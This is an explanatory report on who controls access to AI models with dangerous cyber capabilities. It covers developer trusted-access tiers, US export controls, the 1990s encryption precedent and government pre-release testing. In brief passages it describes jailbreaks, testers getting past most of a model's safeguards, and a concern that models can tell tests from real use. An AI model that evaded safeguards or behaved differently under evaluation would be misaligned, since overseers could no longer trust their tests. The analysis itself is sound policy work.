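# Who controls access to dangerous AI capabilities: developers, governments and allies

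## What is being restricted and who is able to restrict it

Access restrictions on AI models limit who may use a model, for which tasks and from what date. Since April 2026, AI developers and the United States government have restricted several frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The main reason is that some of these models can find and exploit software flaws about as well as skilled human specialists. Biological weapons are another concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

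OpenBSD is an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure and is known for being unusually secure. For 27 years it contained a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting remotely. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found the flaw in early 2026, and Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. A hostile user with the same model could have found the flaw and used it to crash other people's firewalls.

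Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement that some fifty organisations would get the model and the public would not, contains two more examples. One is a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The other is a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Anthropic claims the model found thousands more, in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders can check the flaws that have been repaired, but they have to take the rest partly on trust because, as Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing*, restricting a model also makes its developer's claims about it harder to verify.

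### Why cyber skills are hard to fence off

A capability is dual use if it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Most knowledge is dual use to some degree, so the label alone does little to show what should be restricted. For Fable 5, a model released to the general public in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four classes. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power plants, where attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. Benign use includes debugging and patching. Low-risk dual use includes tasks such as scanning publicly reachable systems. High-risk dual use is the difficult class, and it covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other available models cannot find. A security firm under contract and a criminal gang can make the same high-risk request,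 and a filter based only on the request cannot reliably identify the sender or establish whose permission they have.

Access to cyber skills is harder to decide than access to most other dangerous capabilities, because defenders and attackers both need to find software flaws. A developer can refuse to help anyone write ransomware and lose hardly any honest customers. If it refuses to help anyone look for flaws, it also turns away the people who would fix them. Requests for help with a biological weapon can arguably be refused as easily as requests for ransomware, though ordinary laboratory work also has dual-use problems.

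The problem is worse because finding a flaw has become quick while repairing one is still slow. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that the software's developers must test each patch for conflicts, and then system administrators must test it again while keeping their own services running. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports across the world in 2024. A patch can also help attackers, who sometimes work backwards from it to find the flaw.

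Restricting a model gives defenders a head start on this work, which is the time between their first use of a capability and the day attackers can obtain a comparable one. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) had proposed building policy around this head start a year earlier, under the name "differential access". Its three approaches, from least to most restrictive, are promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. All three give defenders priority.

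Ee and Kraprayoon concede that giving defenders a head start has drawbacks: useful models reach the market later, and only some organisations have the tool. It is also not settled whether AI favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and finds that no single answer covers them. But the case for a head start holds even if attackers don't gain an overall advantage, as long as there is a period in which vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed and defenders make use of it.

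### Hosted models and published weights

How firmly anyone can restrict a model depends on who has its weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and serve the models over the internet, so customers send requests and get answers without having a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

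*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer hosting a model can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses these controls over any downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out.

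A developer can cut off access to a hosted model very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June export ban arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing the two models in question for all users. Nobody could do that to an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release.

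The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors. They also argue for openness because it lets defenders run such models on their own machines and depend less on a handful of companies. Hosting a model doesn't fully contain its capabilities, because another developer can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

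In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. The head start may already be shorter, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), from August, describes a gap that has narrowed considerably.

### The levers each party holds

Developers have the widest set of controls. They decide whether and when to release a model, and they can refuse customers from particular countries. They can also run trusted access programmes, giving a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users they have vetted. Since 6 October 2026 Anthropic has run such a programme in three tiers, and security teams apply for the tier that suits their work.

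Developers use safeguards such as training, filters and monitoring to try to stop models from helping the general public with harmful tasks. Much of the filtering uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing this would annoy people. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep them narrow or expensive and to catch the rest by monitoring.

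Cloud companies can refuse to host a model. Customers reach Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July 2026, Anthropic still had to re-enable it on the three clouds. All three hosts belong to Project Glasswing, so they are not neutral carriers. A single host's refusal does less to restrict an open-weight model, because users can take the file elsewhere.

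The United States government's strongest tool is export control law, which requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". This is why the June directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

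Export law also applies to the computing power behind models. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and other restricted jurisdictions. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters, according to VOA, that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

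Washington's second way to influence developers is through its purchasing. The Pentagon has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that threatens a company's government business. A third way is simply to ask. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request.

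Requests of this kind have had a formal process since 2 June, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to help decide which models are "covered frontier models" and so fall under the order's review process. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

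Sources disagree about how voluntary this is in practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which companies got the newest models. A White House official denied that it gives approvals. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that no company will treat a request as optional after watching what happened to Anthropic in June. The White House is right about the text of the order, but the Center, a left-leaning critic of the administration, seems to have the better argument about the incentives.

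There is still a respectable case for some government role. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that developers pick trusted users without a full view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to act against a model, but it objects to a president doing so in secret and without rules from Congress, because he could then favour friends and punish enemies.

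Allied governments (those with a defence, intelligence or close economic partnership with the United States, such as the other G7 members) have less control over access. They can test models if the developer agrees. They can also regulate their own markets. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's commentary on the report of that name. But while a regulator can keep a model out of its market, it has no comparable power to make a developer offer one. Buying from another country is also awkward, because every company on the Center for American Progress's list of frontier model developers is American or Chinese. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its owner is American. Allies could still build a national model, given enough money, chips and time.

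### Four decisions

In arguments about who controls a model, people often conflate four decisions: whether the model is dangerous, who may use it, when to release it widely, and who may test it. A different party can make each decision.

| Decision | Developer | US government | Allied government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous? | Assesses its own model before release | NSA director designates covered frontier models | Can form a view, if it has tested the model |
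| Who may use it? | Vets users and sets access tiers | Can bar foreign nationals by export control; can help choose early partners | Can restrict use at home; cannot compel a foreign company to supply it |
| When is it released widely? | Sets the date | Can ask for a delay, as with GPT-5.6 | Can delay release in its own market only |
| Who may test it? | Invites testers and agrees terms | Tests by agreement before release | Tests by agreement before release |

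Pre-release testing, in the last row, is easy to mistake for access to use a model, in the second. In pre-release testing, a government body or outside evaluator examines a model before its release. This work falls largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in the United States and to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Testers get the model for a limited time to learn about it, on terms that may include confidentiality and limits on use. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers may miss a dangerous capability because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The Glasswing partners, by contrast, received access to use a model. They could run Mythos Preview on their own code week after week and repair the flaws it found.

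A government can have access to a model for testing even when its citizens aren't allowed to use it. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model launched on 9 June. On 12 June, the American directive barred all foreign nationals, including British citizens, from the model.

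## Earlier controls on software and AI models, 1991 to early 2026

The June 2026 directive rested on export law, which the United States had already tried using to control encryption software in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and spies both need it, so officials faced much the same dual-use problem as they do now with AI models that find software flaws.

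### Encryption as a munition

In June 1991 someone posted a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. The program's author, the American software engineer Philip Zimmermann, denied putting it on the internet. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, his lawyer said he gave it to friends to promote the right to privacy and never intentionally exported it.

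American law at the time classed cryptographic software as a munition, and exporting a munition without a licence was a felony. Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993, according to Reason's *Code Blues*, and he later learned that he was the main target of a grand jury investigation. The case was difficult for prosecutors because no court had ever held that posting a file on the internet amounts to exporting it. In *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, called the idea that posting is exporting a dangerous proposition and argued that legislators should settle the question, not prosecutors through a criminal trial.

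IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that the prosecutor, William Keane, announced on 11 January 1996 that he was dropping the case against Zimmermann, and that he gave no reasons. A mailing-list post by McCullagh (1996) relays Keane's warning in that day's press against concluding that the internet was "now free for export". The law remained as unclear as before, while people around the world were already using PGP.

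In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He sent the department the source code and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department's rules required a licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules left him unable to teach his own algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it in journals. In 1996, a federal district court in California agreed that software could be speech.

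In November 1996 President Clinton then moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods. Bernstein added Commerce to his lawsuit and won again in 1997. *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*, a note by the trade law firm Barnes Richardson, explains that the injunction did not take effect while the government appealed.

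In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, by two judges to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority treated the regulations as a system for licensing publication in advance, which American courts view with great suspicion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The court called this limit on their discretion "little better than no constraint at all", as quoted in the case digest Internet Library.

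Bernstein's victory is a weak precedent. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case, and Commerce relaxed the rules before a rehearing could settle it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the decision therefore binds no other court. The decision also concerned source code, which people write and read, whereas only a machine can use model weights. The paper concludes that the constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. An AI developer who repeated Bernstein's argument would therefore have a weaker case than he did.

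Strong encryption still needed an export licence after the transfer to Commerce, and the new rules counted posting source code on the internet as an export unless the poster kept foreigners from accessing it. The rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters carried thousands of printed pages of its source code abroad and scanned them into computers in Europe.

In January 2000 the US Commerce Department largely lifted its controls on encryption exports. Companies could sell mass-market encryption to most of the world after a single technical review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online after telling the department where to find it.

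### Why the encryption controls failed

Solicitors Journal (2026), a British legal magazine, attributes the failure of the US encryption rules to free availability. Once anyone could get strong encryption elsewhere, the rules handicapped American companies and added little to national security. Each copy of PGP was as good as the original and ran on an ordinary home computer, and foreigners could write their own encryption software.

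The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption somewhat. For several years American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption and kept the strong version for customers at home. But many servers still supported the weak "export-grade" settings in 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, when researchers showed that attackers could force modern connections to fall back on them. This made Americans vulnerable too, although the controls were meant to protect them by keeping strong encryption from adversaries.

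According to Solicitors Journal, today's leading AI models differ in two ways. Their developers host them and so can cut customers off, as Anthropic did in June. Running one also usually takes data-centre-scale hardware, so a thief with the weights would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to run the model.

These differences are real, but neither is permanent. The adversaries that worry officials most include states, which have data centres. The magazine also notes that open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones, on cheaper hardware. Apart from the cost of running it, an open-weight model is in roughly the same position as PGP in 1991. The encryption precedent is therefore a weak argument against restricting a hosted model that nobody else can match, but a fairly strong one against continuing to restrict it once somebody has published an equivalent.

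### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, as shipping physical goods does.

A deemed export can involve source code as well as technology, and the law treats it as an export to the foreign national's own country. An American chip designer may therefore need a licence before showing certain blueprints to a Chinese engineer in its California office. Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose. The definition also excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, so the law treats letting a foreign colleague use a program differently from showing her how it works.

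With a few exceptions, the regulations do not cover material that its owner has published. This makes sense for textbooks and scientific papers, which any foreign government can buy. It also means a developer can escape the controls on software by publishing it.

Export law fits remote use badly, because a customer who uses software on somebody else's machine never receives a copy. Commerce said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service and not in itself an export. On that reasoning, a foreigner who sends questions to a hosted model and reads the answers has not received the model. The regulations would arguably still cover an answer that contained controlled technology, such as a design for a weapon part. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests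 that its supporters doubted whether the existing law was enough. The Senate did not pass the bill.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, followed the same approach. It imposed no new restrictions on people who use a model through an application or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's computers. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic departed from this practice by cutting foreigners off from hosted models.

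The regulations let Commerce impose a new licence requirement on a single company without issuing a new rule. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, which says that certain exports now need a licence because of a risk such as military use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The October 2022 chip rules then set out controls for the whole industry. In April 2025 another letter stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

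A letter can be issued quickly, which helps when a shipment is about to leave. But it does not restrict the recipient's competitors until they get their own letters, and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it. The recipient has few ways to challenge it. The statute behind the export rules exempts them from the usual duty to consult the public first, an exemption the Bureau of Industry and Security invoked for the Diffusion Rule. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observed that courts almost never review the government's export decisions unless the exporter claims a violation of a constitutional right. The Ninth Circuit's complaint about unconstrained officials seems to fit a private letter better than it fitted the encryption rules, which were public.

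### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule extended existing controls on advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the unpublished weights of closed models.

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security used computing power as a stand-in for capability because more training computation generally produces a better model. It argued that controlling models below the threshold would achieve nothing, since they were already stored all over the world, and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that a lot of training does not by itself make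 a model intelligent or risky. He also said that every existing model fell below the threshold. That was probably out of date by the spring of 2025, since outside estimates put Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI had released in February, above it.

The bureau would normally refuse a licence to export such weights to most destinations. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights through a single leak could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and that copying would be hard to stop.

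Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau thought that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. It drew on July 2024 advice from another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The NTIA had recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of banning the release of weights, warning that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge them.

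The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. This was sensible, but it made the scope of American controls depend on what other developers released, including foreign ones. If a Chinese company released a stronger open-weight model, the rule would automatically cover fewer closed models.

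Two further provisions mattered to allies. A model trained abroad could fall under American law if its developer used chips that American law controlled, as nearly all the leading developers did. A French company that trained its own model in France could therefore be subject to American rules. The licence requirement for weights did not apply to deemed exports to employees of companies based in the United States or a listed partner, so a British engineer at an American AI company could keep working with its weights.

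The eighteen partners on the list were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Commentators soon described the result as three tiers.

| Destination | Weights of controlled closed models | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen listed partners | Companies based there need no licence if they meet storage security conditions | Companies based there generally need no licence if they certify compliance |
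| Most other countries | Bureau normally refuses a licence | Bureau normally grants licences up to a national cap; small orders need none |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Bureau normally refuses a licence | Bureau normally refuses a licence |

The standard cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could get up to double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. Individual companies could apply for a validated status with a separate allowance in each country, starting at 633 million units in early 2025 and rising to 5,064 million in 2027. The bureau set these allowances to keep recipients about twelve months behind the frontier. Even the most trusted American companies using the rule's worldwide authorisation had to keep at least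 half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and it argued that storing a model's weights in more places created more opportunities to steal them.

But the list offended countries that considered themselves allies. It included ten of the European Union's twenty-seven members and left out Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, which are all in NATO. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on some member states and that selling advanced chips to the whole EU was in America's economic and security interest. Poland's government also protested. According to the rule, listed countries had measures to prevent diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared security interests, and Poland could fairly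 ask which of these it lacked.

American critics were more worried about lost sales. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution told Reason that the rule put about 150 countries, including India and Brazil, under "a byzantine and problematic set of limits" that would reduce demand for American chips. Mittelsteadt added that American firms needed the foreign revenue to pay for research.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Its reasons included the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to second-tier status. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said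 it would formalise the withdrawal and issue a replacement.

*License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), still contained the exception for the eighteen partners on 7 August 2026, including its references to controlled model weights. The first American attempt to sort countries by their access to frontier models had thus ended with a press announcement and an instruction to officials, but its text remained in the regulations. A later administration would have had less to write if it wanted to try again, and companies were less certain which rules were in force.

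### Voluntary testing from 2023

Other officials had meanwhile begun asking to examine models before release. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give his government early or priority access to their models. In July seven American companies promised the White House to have outside experts test their models before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, a group of governments and developers agreed in principle on government testing of new models, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do the testing. In 2025 the two institutes were renamed UK AISI and CAISI.

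None of this was binding, but in an October 2023 order President Biden used emergency industrial powers to make developers report their own safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the Diffusion Rule later adopted. The order gave the government information but no right to run its own tests or delay a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

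The early promises were also vague enough that companies could be slow to keep them. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to let the British institute test their models before release. The American institute got firmer terms that August, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The two institutes then jointly tested the biological capabilities, cyber capabilities and safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got past most of the built-in safeguards they tried. Anthropic was still entitled to release the model, and did so in October 2024.

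The arrangement suited both sides fairly well. Governments could study models they had no legal power to demand, and developers got free help from security experts. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Companies have good reason to welcome that kind of testing, but less reason to welcome a tester who wants more time or recommends against release. In early 2026 neither institute could make a developer grant more time, withhold a model or continue providing access. UK AISI lost access later that year.

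## Developers choose who gets access, April and May 2026

Because government testing was voluntary, Anthropic could decide who would use Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven outside partners in Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the public learned of the selection.

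### Project Glasswing grows from fifty to two hundred

Anthropic let participants search their own software and open-source software for flaws, and expected them to run test attacks on their own systems. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. In the announcement, Anthropic invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply for access to the model.

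Anthropic held the model back because it did not trust its own safeguards. In May it wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and perhaps causing severe harm. It planned to refine new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model before any general release. Until then, it had to limit the risk of misuse by choosing who could use the model.

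Anthropic soon proposed giving access to about seventy more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). The White House opposed the plan because of concerns about security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement that appeared in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), which also called the talks with the government about new participants collaborative.

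The government had its own interest in who got access. When its officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). If computing power really was short, every new company on the list might have competed with federal agencies for it. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) noted that the two sides had only recently begun to mend ties after Anthropic refused the military unconditional use of its software.

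On 2 June Anthropic went ahead with an expansion more than twice as large. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to about two hundred. It credits several weeks of close collaboration with partners, maintainers and the US government, and does not mention the April objection. On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials a formal role in choosing the early users of later models.

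The new participants included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet security requirements that the announcement does not specify. Anthropic's partner list was later disputed.

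### OpenAI's cyber models and Daybreak

OpenAI had started vetting security users two months before Glasswing. It launched the pilot described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that its restrictions had got in the way of honest work. Individuals could now verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models.

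A week after Glasswing, OpenAI announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also examine compiled programs for malware and flaws without the source code. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." This was fairly clearly a criticism of Anthropic, although OpenAI was also releasing its most permissive model only to a limited group of vetted users at first.

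Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen organisations that had signed up. Eight were American financial firms, including Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs. Five of Glasswing's eleven named partners were also on the list: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. A large American security company or bank could therefore get help from both developers, despite the developers' differences of principle.

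OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. A week earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that the company would work with "the entire ecosystem and the government" to figure out trusted access, Neowin reported. The preview differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already available, mainly in refusing fewer requests, and was not meant to be much more capable. In June OpenAI launched what it called the full version, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber skills, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

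In May OpenAI also introduced Daybreak, which combines these models with its Codex coding tools to find, repair and check flaws while software is being written and maintained. According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, customers could get ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, or GPT-5.5-Cyber. By August OpenAI had reorganised the programme into two access tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

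OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model. Vetting is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Security testers can be told to attack only machines they own or have permission to test, but there is no equally simple rule for which experiments a biologist may plan.

### How trusted access works

An organisation that wants OpenAI's cyber access first fills in a form about itself, its contact person and how it intends to use the models. The form includes the contract terms, which are in English even in the Lithuanian edition, OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*. The applicant warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. It then goes through an identity check involving a government identity document and basic business information.

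OpenAI also considers the applicant's purpose. Customers may use the models for defensive work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the factors in a decision as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. OpenAI staff have to judge the last factor. Neither payment nor approval for the ordinary trusted tier guarantees access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

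OpenAI's models accept more requests from approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. If a user asks for a working attack on the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts that request too, and in OpenAI's example it built the attack tool and tried it on a local test server.

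The example request doesn't prove that the user owns the live address, so OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting, the customer's word and whatever its monitoring detects afterwards. Classifiers still monitor for suspicious activity, and safeguards are still meant to block requests such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

Monitoring can conflict with customers' need for confidentiality. Some businesses pay for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that permissive models may be unavailable on those terms, and that access through another company's platform may also be limited, because OpenAI has less information about who is using the models and why. A security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may have to choose between keeping that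 promise and using the more permissive model.

Approved customers could also pass access on, deliberately or not. OpenAI forbids them to share their credentials or resell the capability without written consent. It also tells them to keep a separate workspace for internal security work, so that the model doesn't answer requests from their own customers. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using the most permissive models to have phishing-resistant logins, because a criminal who steals a vetted account avoids the vetting.

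The contract lets OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary "in its sole discretion". A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim, and the usual limits on liability do not apply.

The checks can also fail without explanation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported passing the identity check but still getting a message that they were unverified or ineligible. Support staff reportedly could neither find the reason nor escalate the case. The applicant said Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, had approved them instantly. This is one anecdote, and the cause may have been an ordinary bug, but an honest defender in that position had no obvious way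 to appeal.

### Two ways of choosing

Anthropic mainly considered how much damage an attack on an organisation's software would do. OpenAI considered who the applicant was and whether their work was legitimate. Anthropic's approach puts a scarce tool where repairs protect the most people, which makes sense if only fifty organisations can have it, but it does little for a small company that writes software for a few hospitals. That company could get access under OpenAI's approach, which requires trusting many more people whom OpenAI knows less well.

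OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and would automate the checks over time. Such checks can confirm an applicant's identity but can't easily, if at all, measure their ability to strengthen the ecosystem. At its top tier, the programme was therefore closer to Anthropic's hand-picking than OpenAI's principles suggest.

The companies were also restricting different things. Anthropic was deciding who could use its most capable model at all, while OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and was deciding who could have fewer refusals. Some of their apparent disagreement over principle probably came from this difference, because favouring broad access is much easier when the underlying model is already on sale.

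### What the defenders found and fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has the clearest results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its team had identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. This was not a controlled comparison of the two models, as the team may have searched differently or for longer. Still, Firefox's own developers accepted and shipped these fixes, which is better evidence than a model's list of suspected flaws.

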